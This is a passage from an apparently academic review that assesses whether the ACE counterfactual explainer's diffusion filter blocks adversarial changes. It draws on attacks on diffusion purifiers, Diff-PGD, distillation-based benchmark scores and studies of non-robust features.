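| Approximation of the filter's gradient | BPDA | 81.40 |
| Adjoint method | AutoAttack | 70.64 |
| Adjoint method | PGD | 74.38 |
| Backpropagation through a shortened chain | AutoAttack | 63.60 |
| Backpropagation through a shortened chain | PGD | 46.84 |

The best attack thus lowers the purified classifier's accuracy by about 42 percentage points, although it changes no pixel value by more than about 3% of the full range. This attack also most resembles ACE, since it combines PGD with backpropagation through a shortened chain. One difference is that Lee and Kim average the gradient over several draws of noise before each step, whereas ACE uses one draw per round.

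GDMP, another diffusion-based purifier, did even worse, falling from 75.59% under an approximate attack to 24.06%. But when Lee and Kim limited the Euclidean size of the whole perturbation to 0.5, they measured 79.45% for DiffPure, close to the 78.58% that Nie and colleagues had reported. This limit is much tighter than 8/255 per value, which allows a Euclidean size of up to 1.74 in a CIFAR-10 image. The filter seems to withstand very small perturbations, even when the attacker has good gradients.

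Nie and colleagues had checked whether their defence merely spoiled the attacker's gradients. They ran Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and it reduced accuracy less than the gradient-based attacks did, leaving it at 85.42%. They took this as a sign that the gradients were sound. Lee and Kim's results show that the check wasn't sensitive enough.

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, also think that practical difficulties had protected the purifiers. A long denoising chain amounts to thousands of network layers, so gradients can vanish or explode. Backpropagating through it takes a lot of memory, and the random noise makes the gradients unstable. Their attack adds a second loss that drives the denoiser's reconstructions away from the noisy images they should match. They report that the attack reduced accuracy by over 20% on CIFAR-10 and over 10% on ImageNet compared with earlier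 attacks.

ACE has no loss term that provokes denoising errors, so these reductions may exaggerate the risk for ACE. But the difficulties that hindered attackers hardly affect ACE's short chain, which makes it easier both to compute an explanation and to get an adversarial pattern through the filter. Kang and colleagues also found that purifiers with shorter chains are easier to attack, which is a reason to be most wary of ACE's street scenes.

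The results on faces are closer to ACE's own use. Nie and colleagues attacked a smile classifier on CelebA HQ with changes of up to 16/255, using only an approximation of the filter's gradient. Accuracy fell from 89.78% to 55.73% when the filter added noise up to 40% of the chain, and from 87.62% to 59.12% when it added noise up to 50%. So small changes misled the classifier on roughly a third of the faces, even though the filter added much more noise than ACE's does. A classifier for eyeglasses lost only three or four points, and Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to smiles being harder to classify. ACE explained different classifiers, but this result casts doubt on whether its weaker filter blocks such changes.

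Two other findings by Nie and colleagues fit the earlier calculation of the denoiser's gains. When they removed the randomness from the reverse chain, accuracy under attack dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%, while accuracy on unattacked images stayed at about 90%. In the calculation, a deterministic chain let faint patterns through more easily, although the random chain may do better partly because randomness makes effective attacks harder to find. Nie and colleagues also acknowledge that purification can't deal with colour-related corruptions. In the calculation, a slight shift in brightness passed through the filter almost unchanged.

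### Diff-PGD beside ACE

Whereas the attacks above were meant to test defences, Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, attack through the filter in order to make better adversarial images. Their method, Diff-PGD, is meant to deceive a classifier with pictures that look natural. In the notation used for ACE, with $\alpha$ as the step size, one step of each method reads

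$$\text{ACE:}\quad x' \leftarrow x' - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x'}\big[L_{class}(F_\tau(x'); y') + \lambda_d\, d(x',x)\big],$$

$$\text{Diff-PGD:}\quad x' \leftarrow P_{x,\epsilon}\big(x' + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x'} L_{class}(F_\tau(x'); y)\big).$$

ACE subtracts the gradient's sign to lower the loss for a target class $y'$, while Diff-PGD adds it to raise the loss for the correct class $y$. When there are only two classes, such as smiling and not smiling, both rules move every pixel in the same direction, apart from ACE's distance term, because making one class less probable makes the other more probable. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, Diff-PGD has an easier task than ACE because it can succeed with any wrong class.

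| | ACE | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Image the classifier receives | Noised and denoised $x'$ | Noised and denoised $x'$ |
| Path of the gradient | Back through the denoiser to $x'$ | Back through the denoiser to $x'$ |
| Limit on the change | None, but a distance penalty | 16/255 per pixel value |
| Rounds | 50 | 10 |
| Filter on ImageNet | 5 of 25 steps (20%) | 3 of 50 steps (6%) |
| Aim | A visible, meaningful change | Deception without a visible change |

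Diff-PGD's main results are less relevant to ACE because they use a weaker filter. But Xue and colleagues also show ImageNet examples with noise up to 20% of the chain, the same share as ACE's, and a perturbation limit of 32/255. They report that these images still look realistic and fool the classifier.

Diff-PGD returns two images, the perturbed $x'$ and its denoised version $F_\tau(x')$. ACE's first stage produces a corresponding pair, the pre-explanation and the filtered image. Xue and colleagues describe the perturbed image as noisier and harder to purify, and the denoised one as both realistic and adversarial. The 16/255 limit applies only to the perturbed image, so the denoised one can differ from the original by more.

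In a test of how convincing the results are, 87 people saw ten photographs, each in three versions: the original, one attacked with ordinary PGD and one attacked with Diff-PGD. They judged the Diff-PGD version realistic more often than the PGD version. The test did not measure whether the attacked pictures still showed the same object.

A faster variant of Diff-PGD treats the denoiser's Jacobian as a constant, much like the shortcut in DiME. It fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images with the limit of 16/255 and on 98.8% with 8/255. Diff-PGD also fooled two vision transformers on at least 99.6% of images.

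Ordinary PGD left high-frequency noise that had little to do with the picture, whereas Diff-PGD's changes were smoother and followed local patterns in the image. Jeanneret and colleagues base ACE on the hypothesis that diffusion models are good at avoiding "high-frequency and out-of-distribution perturbations". Even if this hypothesis is correct, a smooth, realistic-looking pattern could still survive denoising and mislead the classifier.

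Xue and colleagues then tested whether purification would undo the attack. They made the images with noise up to 4% of the chain and purified them with noise up to 10%, so the purifier was stronger than the filter used in the attack. The table gives the share of images that still fooled each classifier after purification. Only the first classifier was used in the attack.

| Classifier | Ordinary PGD | Diff-PGD, perturbed image | Diff-PGD, denoised image |
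|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35% | 88% | 72% |
| ResNet-101 | 18% | 38% | 36% |
| ResNet-18 | 26% | 36% | 37% |
| WRN-50 | 20% | 32% | 36% |
| WRN-101 | 17% | 28% | 36% |

Most ACE flips survive the full chain, but most of Diff-PGD's deceptive images also survive a filter they weren't made for, so this kind of survival can't distinguish meaningful changes from deceptive ones.

The other rows suggest that the changes fool the classifier without turning the pictured object into something else. If Diff-PGD had changed the object, all five classifiers should have labeled it differently. But the four networks that the attack hadn't used each misclassified at most 38% of the images. Some of those errors are probably ordinary mistakes, because purification also makes classifiers less accurate on clean photographs.

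Without purification, both kinds of Diff-PGD image fooled the other four networks more often than ordinary PGD images did. Xue and colleagues explain this by saying that attacks in "semantic space" transfer better. They may be right, but transfer doesn't prove that a change is meaningful to people, because networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same non-robust features. For the same reason, agreement from a second classifier is only limited evidence that a flip is genuine.

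### Misleading images inside the manifold

An adversarial pattern can survive denoising because the denoiser makes mistakes, which a better diffusion model could avoid. It can also survive because the changed picture is realistic but the classifier gets it wrong.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele demonstrated the second possibility in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They searched for adversarial examples only on the image manifold and still found them. They regard such examples as ordinary generalisation errors, the kind that any classifier makes on new data. On-manifold errors are common, since the ordinary ResNet50 mentioned earlier misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet test photographs, which are real and so lie on the manifold by definition. An attack has to find such an error close to the photograph it starts from.

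The experiments on purification don't show how often such an error lies nearby. Xue and colleagues cite their changes' resistance to purification as evidence that the changes are in-distribution. But the purifier was the same kind of diffusion filter as the attack used, so the images may exploit errors the two share. StAdv, an attack that shifts parts of the picture slightly instead of adding noise, provides somewhat better evidence. In one comparison by Nie and colleagues, DiffPure kept 70.0% accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value but only 55.0% against StAdv. The gap could arise because denoisers have trouble with changes that don't look like noise, although Nie and colleagues think StAdv simply perturbs the images more.

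The cause hardly matters to an ACE user looking at a single case, because either kind of pattern changes the classifier's decision in a way the visible edit doesn't explain. It matters for improving the method, since a better denoiser can help only against the first kind.

### Whether passing the filter certifies a meaningful change

These findings support a short argument:

1. A change passes ACE's filter if the classifier puts the denoised image in the target class.
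2. Optimising through the same kind of filter can produce changes that pass this test although nothing relevant to the class has changed for a human viewer.
3. If both meaningful and deceptive changes can pass a test, passing it doesn't show which kind a given change is.
4. So passing the filter doesn't certify a semantic change.

The argument depends on the second premise, since the first describes what the attack optimises and the third is a point of logic. Diff-PGD supports the second premise directly for ImageNet, mostly with a weaker filter than ACE's. The attacks on DiffPure support it for stronger filters, including one used with a smile classifier. The premise could still fail for ACE's exact settings, but that would be odd given that it holds for both weaker and stronger filters.

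A defender of ACE can accept all this and reply that Diff-PGD makes faint changes because of its size limit. It can change each pixel value by at most 16/255, which is too little to paint stripes on a horse, so it has to find a faint change or fail. ACE can make either faint or visible changes, and the filter makes it harder for the faint ones to work. Its images do often contain visible edits, including stripes, frowns and redder cheeks. On this view, Diff-PGD shows that small deceptive changes are possible for many photographs, but not that ACE makes them.

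I think the reply is right about what Diff-PGD proves, but it puts too much trust in the missing limit. With its default step of 1/255, ACE can't leave Diff-PGD's 16/255 range during its first 16 rounds. If a faint pattern flips the class in that time, the search loses most of its reason to add anything visible. For two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla L_{class} = -(1-p)\,\nabla s,$$

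where $p$ is the probability of the target class and $s$ is its logit. Once $p$ reaches 0.99, the gradient has only about a hundredth of the strength it had when $p$ was close to zero. The distance penalty keeps its strength and pulls weakly supported pixels back towards the original. This follows from ACE's objective and isn't a measurement of what happens in practice. Whether the faint pattern or the visible edit gets there first will depend on the classifier, the image and the noise level.

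Removing the limit doesn't guarantee a meaningful change either. Xue and colleagues removed it for attacks with printed patches, which they optimised through the filter and attached to real objects. One plainly visible patch, made from a picture of a green apple, led the classifier to label a computer mouse as an artichoke, although the patch didn't change what the object was.

Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes ACE finds are adversarial rather than genuine changes of class. They call high cheekbones "a realistic adversarial feature" for the smile classifier and list finding "natural adversarial examples" as one of ACE's advantages. This is reasonable, because a developer can see the cheekbones and test their effect. An adversarial change spoils the explanation only when it is hidden, particularly if a visible edit seems to account for the flip.

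## Independent tests of whether the flips are genuine

An invisible perturbation scores well on realism and closeness, so a test of ACE needs a score that such a perturbation would fail. Bender and colleagues introduced one in June 2025 and used it to compare ACE with DiME, FastDiME (a faster variant of DiME) and their own method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). They tested all four on six classifiers, four of which had learned a shortcut that the researchers had planted in the training data.

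### A distilled copy as the judge

The non-adversarial rate (NA) depends on a second network. Bender and colleagues train it to reproduce the outputs of the classifier under study, a procedure called distillation, but start it from different random weights. They then run every image that flipped the classifier through this copy and count how many flip it too:

$$\mathrm{NA} = \frac{N_{\text{both flipped}}}{N_{\text{classifier flipped}}}.$$

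A perturbation that adds a visible smile should change the predicted class in both the classifier and a copy with different weights. If the perturbation only exploits a quirk of the classifier's weights, the copy should still put the image in its original class.

A copy of the classifier is a better test of a flip than an independent classifier trained on cleaner data. Suppose a smile classifier relies on a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. An image that differs from the original only in this tag correctly explains the classifier's decision. A classifier trained without the shortcut would give both images the same label, so the flip would look adversarial. The copy has probably learned to rely on the tag too, so it can confirm the flip.

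"Adversarial" therefore has a narrower meaning in NA than in the definition given at the start. Adding a copyright tag doesn't change anyone's expression, so an image whose classification flips because of the tag is an adversarial example by Freiesleben's criterion. The flip still counts as non-adversarial under NA if the tag flips both networks' predictions.

### Six classifiers, with and without planted shortcuts

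Two of the classifiers learned to recognise smiles and blond hair from ordinary CelebA photographs. To train two others, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), Bender and colleagues added a mark resembling a copyright tag to the bottom right corner of the photographs, so that the mark correlated with the label "smiling".

The fifth classifier was trained on Square, an artificial dataset in which the correct class depends on the brightness of a small square. The background's brightness is usually correlated with the square's, and the background covers far more pixels, so the network learns to use the background. The sixth was trained on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue. All the malignant samples in its training set came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

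| Task and network | Planted shortcut | ACE flip rate (%) | ACE NA (%) | SCE flip rate (%) | SCE NA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, ResNet-18 | None | 99.0 | 98.0 | 81.0 | 92.6 |
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | None | 51.0 | 80.4 | 91.0 | 97.8 |
| Smile, ResNet-18 | Copyright tag | 34.0 | 55.9 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| Smile, ViT | Copyright tag | 59.0 | 54.6 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| Square, ResNet-18 | Background brightness | 3.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.1 |
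| Camelyon17, ResNet-18 | Hospital | 56.5 | 29.2 | 53.0 | 100.0 |

The plain smile classifier provides the best evidence for ACE. ACE flipped nearly every image, nearly all the flips carried over to the copy, and both rates were higher than SCE's. Jeanneret and colleagues also developed ACE on smiles, and changing a smile alters only a small part of the picture, which keeps the distance penalty low. Blond hair covers a larger area, and ACE flipped only half of the images on that task.

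ACE did much worse on classifiers with a planted shortcut. With the copyright tag, only a little over half of its flips carried over, with almost the same figures for both networks, so the problem isn't limited to ResNets. On Camelyon17, more than two thirds of its flips failed to carry over to the copy. The percentages are consistent with a test of 200 images. If that was the size, 33 of 113 flips carried over, with a sampling error of about eight percentage points either way.

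Bender and colleagues blame the classifier's erratic responses along the image manifold, which ACE's filter can't block. The earlier calculation of the denoiser's gains suggests two more specific explanations, though nobody has tested them on these data. Tissue images are full of fine, variable texture, so a denoiser trained on them should let many faint patterns through. The copyright tag, like the glasses in that calculation, is easy to see but hard to change gradually at a low noise level, which may make the attack more likely to use a faint pattern instead.

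The images support the low scores. Bender and colleagues report that all four methods worked quite well on smiles, but that on the harder tasks ACE often flipped the classifier's prediction with images that were hard to tell from the originals.

### When few images flip

NA excludes every image that the method failed to flip. On Square, ACE has an NA of 100%, but it flipped only 3.4% of the images. These few may have been almost on the decision boundary already, where a slight change in brightness would flip both networks' predictions. Bender and colleagues write that SCE has the best NA on five of the six classifiers, but this is true only if we ignore ACE's 100% on Square.

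Multiplying the flip rate by NA avoids this problem. The result is the share of all attempted images that flip both the classifier and its copy:

| Task and network | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, ResNet-18 | 97.0 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 |
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | 41.0 | 59.0 | 39.2 | 89.0 |
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 19.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 94.0 |
| Smile with tag, ViT | 32.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 42.5 |
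| Square, ResNet-18 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 96.1 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-18 | 16.5 | 41.5 | 46.5 | 53.0 |

By this measure, ACE is the best method for plain smiles and the worst for Square and Camelyon17.

The comparison with DiME also bears on whether backpropagating through the denoiser helps, since DiME avoids it. ACE has the higher NA on five of the six classifiers, with 55.9% against 12.4% for the ResNet-18 trained with the tag. On the Camelyon17 classifier, DiME has the higher NA, at 44.6% against 29.2%. One would expect ACE to do better if the denoiser's Jacobian weakens faint patterns in the gradient. But DiME flipped more images than ACE on every classifier, so part of ACE's advantage may come from having flipped only the easier ones.

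### What a transferred flip can still hide

A high NA doesn't prove that the visible edit caused the flip. The copy can learn the same non-robust features as the classifier, especially since it is trained to match the classifier's outputs. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, which Bender and several colleagues published in October 2026, acknowledges this. A pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would get a perfect NA, even if it looked meaningless to a person.

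NA can also miss a hidden pattern that doesn't transfer at all. Take an invented example in which an attack raises the classifier's logit from −3 to +3. The visible edit contributes $v$ and a hidden pattern contributes $h$, so $v + h = 6$. Suppose the copy responds fully to the visible edit but only with a fraction $\rho$ of the classifier's strength to the hidden pattern. The image then flips the copy if

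$$-3 + v + \rho h > 0.$$

If there is no visible edit, $h$ is 6, and the image passes as long as the copy responds to the pattern with more than half the original strength. If the visible edit contributes 2 of the 6 points, the image passes once $\rho$ exceeds 0.25. If the visible edit contributes slightly more than 3, the image passes even when $\rho$ is zero. Almost half the change in the classifier's logit could then come from a pattern that works on no other network, and NA would still be 100%. ACE's 98.0% on smiles therefore rules out flips that rest mainly on the weights of one network, but each flip could still include a substantial hidden contribution.

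NA can also undercount genuine edits. The copy's decision boundary won't be in exactly the same place as the classifier's, so a genuine edit that only just flips the classifier may not flip the copy. This should affect SCE more than ACE, because SCE stops as soon as the class has flipped, whereas ACE completes a fixed number of rounds. But SCE also follows the gradients of a distilled copy during its search, and an image that flips both the classifier and one distilled copy will probably flip another.

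### Whether the images help to repair a classifier

Bender and colleagues used two further scores on the classifiers with planted shortcuts. The *dominant rate* measures whether a method changes the feature that the classifier mainly uses:

$$\mathrm{DR} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}.$$

$R_{\text{true}}$ is how often the dominant feature outweighs its competitor in the classifier's decisions, and $R_{\text{actual}}$ is how often the dominant feature changes in the counterfactual images. A value far below 100% means the explanations mostly point to the less important feature.

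The *gain* measures whether the images are useful for correcting the classifier. The procedure has four steps:

1. The method produces counterfactual images for the flawed classifier.
2. A simulated teacher, which knows the correct features, judges whether each image changed the feature that defines the class or only something irrelevant.
3. Images with only an irrelevant change go into the training data with their original label, and the classifier trains again.
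4. The researchers measure accuracy on test data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the class.

The gain is the share of the original errors that the repair removes:

$$\mathrm{Gain} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{after}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{before}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{before}}}.$$

For the tag, the second and third steps produce photographs in which it has changed but the person's expression hasn't. Training on these photographs teaches the classifier to ignore the tag.

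| Task and network | ACE DR (%) | SCE DR (%) | ACE gain (%) | DiME gain (%) | FastDiME gain (%) | SCE gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 70.0 | 81.7 | 37.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 69.6 |
| Smile with tag, ViT | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 30.9 |
| Square, ResNet-18 | 36.7 | 103.9 | 0.0 | 9.3 | −3.3 | 93.4 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-18 | 12.8 | 64.8 | 7.0 | −3.8 | 16.3 | 22.0 |

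ACE's images were clearly useful for finding the tag, and much more useful than DiME's or FastDiME's. They helped little with the tissue classifier and not at all with the one trained on Square.

ACE did better on the tag in a second experiment. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) tested several explainers in the same repair procedure, with 1,000 training samples and a slightly imperfect link between shortcut and class. They measured average accuracy over four groups of images, with and without the shortcut in each class. On the smile task, ACE raised it from 51.4% to 79.4% and SCE to 79.6%. Both gains are about 58%, whereas SCE's gain was nearly twice ACE's in the earlier comparison. On Square and Camelyon17, ACE again brought no improvement, leaving accuracy at 51.1% and 55.3%, while SCE reached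 94.5% and 78.7%.

These repairs don't show how many of ACE's flips are genuine. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, a few reasonable images may be enough to repair a classifier on a simple dataset, so ACE could match SCE on the tag even if many of its other images were adversarial. A low gain doesn't show that the images were adversarial either. The 2025 repair study attributes the older methods' weaker results to searches that fail to converge, a bias towards features that cover few pixels, and too little variety, all of which can happen without adversarial images.

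A high gain is harder to explain without genuine flips. In the repair study, a teacher that answered at random reduced accuracy to chance on a version of Square with a weaker shortcut, so adding images isn't enough to repair a classifier. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* slightly overstates the case when it calls gain its only score that is immune to adversarial images, on the grounds that they teach the classifier nothing. Training on adversarial images with their original labels is a form of adversarial training, and on the toy data of Tsipras and colleagues it moves a classifier from faint features to a strong one. But a copyright tag is a strong feature, so such training probably wouldn't stop the classifier from using it.

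### Removing the diffusion filter from SCE

SCE, which also passes gradients back through a denoiser, provides the clearest evidence that a diffusion filter removes something adversarial. Bender and colleagues took out one component of SCE at a time and tested each version on Square.

| Version of SCE | Flip rate (%) | NA (%) | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| Without the diffusion filter | 48.5 | 41.4 | 32.8 |
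| Without the smoothed copy of the classifier | 2.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Without the components that keep changes sparse | 100.0 | 93.6 | 68.7 |
| Without the component that diversifies the images | 98.0 | 89.0 | 89.9 |

Without the filter, the method flipped fewer than half of the images, and more than half of those flips failed in the distilled copy. Only 20.1% of all attempts flipped both networks, compared with 96.1% for the complete method. The gain, which is measured without a distilled network, was also lower. This version still used a diffusion model for repainting, so the experiment may understate what diffusion contributes.

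Square is an unusually easy dataset for a filter, though, because its images vary in only four ways: the square's two coordinates and the two brightness levels. Practically any faint texture is therefore off the image manifold, and an ideal denoiser would remove almost all of it. The experiment shows that the filter can block off-manifold changes, as the theory predicts. But photographs and tissue samples contain faint textures of their own, so we can't use the drop from 96.1% to 41.4% to estimate how much the filter blocks in a photograph.

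The same table helps explain why ACE flipped so few Square images. Without its smoothed copy of the classifier, SCE works much more like ACE and flips 2.0% of images, close to ACE's 3.4%. Bender and colleagues think the older methods get stuck in local minima or where the classifier's output hardly changes. ACE therefore seems to have failed on Square because its search failed, which is a different problem from returning adversarial images.

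### The 2026 benchmark

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* tests ACE again, alongside SCE and a new method, DiDAE, which edits an image's representation without using the classifier's gradients. The tests cover Square, blond hair and Camelyon17. This time the blond-hair classifier also had a planted shortcut, because the person's sex predicted the hair-colour label in 98% of its training images. Each method had two attempts per image, and the older methods used their published default settings.

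The table gives NA, the gain and the *non-adversarial flip rate*, which is the share of all starting images for which the method's most confident attempt flips both the classifier and the distilled copy. Because the rate counts every starting image, a method can't score well by flipping only a few easy ones.

| Task | Method | Non-adversarial flip rate (%) | NA (%) | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
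| Square | ACE | 1.2 | 58.4 | 38.8 |
| | SCE | 92.1 | 93.4 | 90.6 |
| | DiDAE | 81.9 | 84.3 | 77.0 |
| Blond hair | ACE | 25.0 | 32.7 | 7.1 |
| | SCE | 96.5 | 96.5 | 23.4 |
| | DiDAE | 58.9 | 82.7 | 35.5 |
| Camelyon17 | ACE | 19.0 | 33.6 | 7.4 |
| | SCE | 43.0 | 78.9 | 22.2 |
| | DiDAE | 58.3 | 61.7 | 35.0 |

ACE's NA on Square has fallen from 100% to 58.4%, averaged over four complete runs, which confirms that the earlier figure was unreliable. The gain of 38.8% is no more reliable, because its standard deviation across the runs is also 38.8 points. Two runs with no gain and two with gains of about 78% would produce these figures.

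On Camelyon17, ACE's results were similar to those from 2025. Its NA was 33.6%, compared with 29.2% in 2025, and its gain was 7.4%, compared with 7.0%. This makes Camelyon17 the most consistent evidence against ACE. SCE's NA on the same task fell from 100% to 78.9%.

ACE's NA for blond hair dropped much further, from 80.4% to 32.7%. The two figures are for different classifiers, and the newer one had learned a strong shortcut, so the shortcut rather than chance may have caused the drop. Both real-image results for ACE come from a single run, because each run takes days on a graphics card.

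ACE made faint, low-contrast changes to most of the sixteen randomly chosen faces, and the benchmark paper attributes this low score to those changes. In this case, visual inspection and the distilled copy lead to the same conclusion.

The tests give conflicting results for SCE. Its NA for blond hair is 96.5%, yet many of its images flipped the classifier with masks and textures that don't belong on a face. The benchmark paper cites these masks and textures as an example of meaningless changes that transfer between networks. So the concern about shared patterns applies in practice, including to the method that had done best on NA in 2025.

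The Camelyon17 results show another way that scores computed by networks can mislead. ACE's dominant rate there was 12.8% in 2025. The 2026 paper replaces the dominant rate with *unbiasedness*, on which ACE scores 93.9%. Unbiasedness uses a different network to measure the features and checks which of two features changed more in each image. The larger change counts even if both are tiny, so ACE can get a high score with an edit that nobody could see.

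All the evaluations of ACE described so far come from one research group in Berlin, which was promoting its own explainer in each of them. The group had no role in developing ACE, but it chose the datasets, invented NA, and ran ACE with default settings on data for which nobody had tuned it. ACE's flip rate can vary a great deal between tests, as Qiao and colleagues' results showed. In the group's favour, its newest paper reports where SCE beats DiDAE and criticises SCE's images. I trust the finding that many of ACE's flips on Camelyon17 fail to transfer, since it appeared in both benchmarks. I am much less certain of the exact gap between ACE and its rivals.

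### An earlier check with a random network

Before these comparisons, *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* examined guided diffusion in 2023 without proposing a competing method. It tested DVCE- and DiME-type methods, which steer the denoising process, but not ACE. Its results still help show how far a denoiser alone protects against adversarial changes.

The aim of the experiment was to change each of 300 ImageNet photographs into a closely related target class, such as a cheetah into a leopard. The classifier received a denoised estimate of the image at every step. In the standard version, an adversarially trained classifier also helped determine the direction of each change, as Augustin and colleagues had proposed. Other classifiers then checked whether the finished image belonged to the target class.

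The classifiers under study included the AlexNet with random weights mentioned earlier and SimCLR, which learns most of its features from unlabelled images. The table shows how often the guiding classifier assigned the images to the target class, and the range of results from the other trained classifiers. The figures without the helper were derived from the changes that the study reports.

| Guiding classifier | Own verdict, with helper | Other classifiers, with helper | Own verdict, no helper | Other classifiers, no helper |
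|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 84% | 65–76% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 98% | 3–10% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 83% | 1–20% |
| Swin transformer | 90% | 30–64% | 71% | 1–28% |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–20% | 57% | 1–3% |
| Random AlexNet | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |

Other classifiers put 14% to 23% of the images made for the random network in the target class when the helper was used, and at most 4% when it wasn't. The earlier conclusion that the helper had supplied the meaningful changes is based on this difference. The study recommends discarding any image that doesn't flip the classifier under study, which would have removed every image made for the random network. But that wouldn't solve the problem for a trained classifier, because a faint pattern may flip the classifier while the image's visible features come from the helper.

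Without the helper, the ordinary classifiers had only the denoiser to prevent adversarial changes. AlexNet, ConvNeXt and the Swin transformer then accepted between 71% and 98% of their own images, but other classifiers accepted at most 28%. SimCLR is an especially clear case because removing the helper raised its own acceptance rate from 45% to 57%, while other networks accepted almost none of the images.

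Testing the images on these independently trained networks is stricter than testing them on a distilled copy of the classifier. Some of the networks are not very accurate, and the ordinary AlexNet classifies only 63.3% of ImageNet test images correctly. An image that correctly revealed a peculiarity of the classifier under study would also fail the test. But the difference between the robust network and the ordinary ones is too large for these reasons alone to explain.

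The results may not apply to ACE, because guided diffusion keeps steering the image until the noise is almost gone, whereas ACE adds noise up to the same level $\tau$ in every round. They do replicate, on 300 photographs, what Augustin and colleagues saw with the barely altered ladybird.

### Tests that are still missing

None of the evaluations above tested what people could learn from ACE's images. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* proposes a study in which viewers would judge unselected images from every method without knowing which method made each one. In such a study, viewers could also name the change and then predict how the classifier would label new photographs. If they could see a change but predicted no better than before, the visible edit would probably not be what flipped the classifier. User studies of attribution maps, which highlight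 the parts of an image that matter to a classifier, give a reason to doubt automatic scores here. In those studies, which the paper mentions, such scores hardly predicted how useful the maps were to people.

The re-spacing test used the same diffusion network that had guided the attack, so it would also help to filter ACE's finished images with a separately trained denoiser and count how many flips remain. In the closest existing test, *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) applies Gaussian blur to counterfactual images and measures how many stay in the target class. On handwritten digits, blur reduced that share from 100% to 79% for C3LT, an explainer based on a generative model, which suggests that some of its flips depended on fine detail.

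But blur is not a reliable detector. On images of blood cells, an ordinary PGD attack succeeded 99% of the time both before and after blurring. On the same images, 99% of the smallest edits made by Chowdhury and colleagues' own method also survived, although they describe the example they show as adversarial. A second denoiser would be a harder test than blur because it redraws fine detail to look like real images. The test would need a control group of unattacked photographs from the target class, to show how many labels the filtering changes by itself. If flips disappeared more often than the control labels changed, the excess would have depended on errors of ACE's own denoiser. The surviving flips could still be adversarial, since most of Diff-PGD's images also survived purification.

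Two of the experiments described above could be repeated with ACE. First, ACE could be run on a network with random weights. Because ACE has no robust helper, any recognisable smile in the result would have to come from the diffusion model. Second, NA could be measured again on faces and tissue samples with ACE's filter removed, since the only such figures so far come from SCE and a dataset of grey squares.

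## What the explanation loses when imperceptible features are filtered out

ACE's filter can also mislead viewers when a classifier relies on a pattern that people can't see, because removing the pattern hides part of how the classifier works. Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial noise "contains meaningful changes", but they filter out the noise because viewers can't see those changes.

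### Imperceptible patterns that predict the class

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether adversarial perturbations contain anything that helps to classify ordinary photographs. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50.
2. For each training image they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that shifted every class to the next one on the list.
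3. They used PGD to alter the image slightly, so that the network put it in the target class, and gave it the target label.
4. They trained a new network on the altered images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, because a picture that still shows a dog may be labelled "cat". On CIFAR-10 the perturbations had a Euclidean size of at most 0.5, which is about two of the 256 brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly. Restricted ImageNet, the other dataset, sorts photographs into nine broad groups such as dogs and birds. The table gives the new network's accuracy on unaltered test photographs.

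| Training images | CIFAR-10 (%) | Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The test with shifted labels is harder because every dog picture in that training set has the same wrong label, so a network that learned what dogs look like would misclassify every dog in the test set. The new network still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned from the perturbations faint patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

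Ilyas and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network. Accuracy fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with shifted ones. A network can therefore learn the class from small perturbations only if they come from a network that uses the faint patterns.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained normally on these images reached 85.4% accuracy, about ten points less than one trained on the originals. This suggests that these features account for most but not all of the accuracy. The ten-point gap is only a rough measure of what the faint patterns contribute, because rebuilding the images also changed them in other ways.

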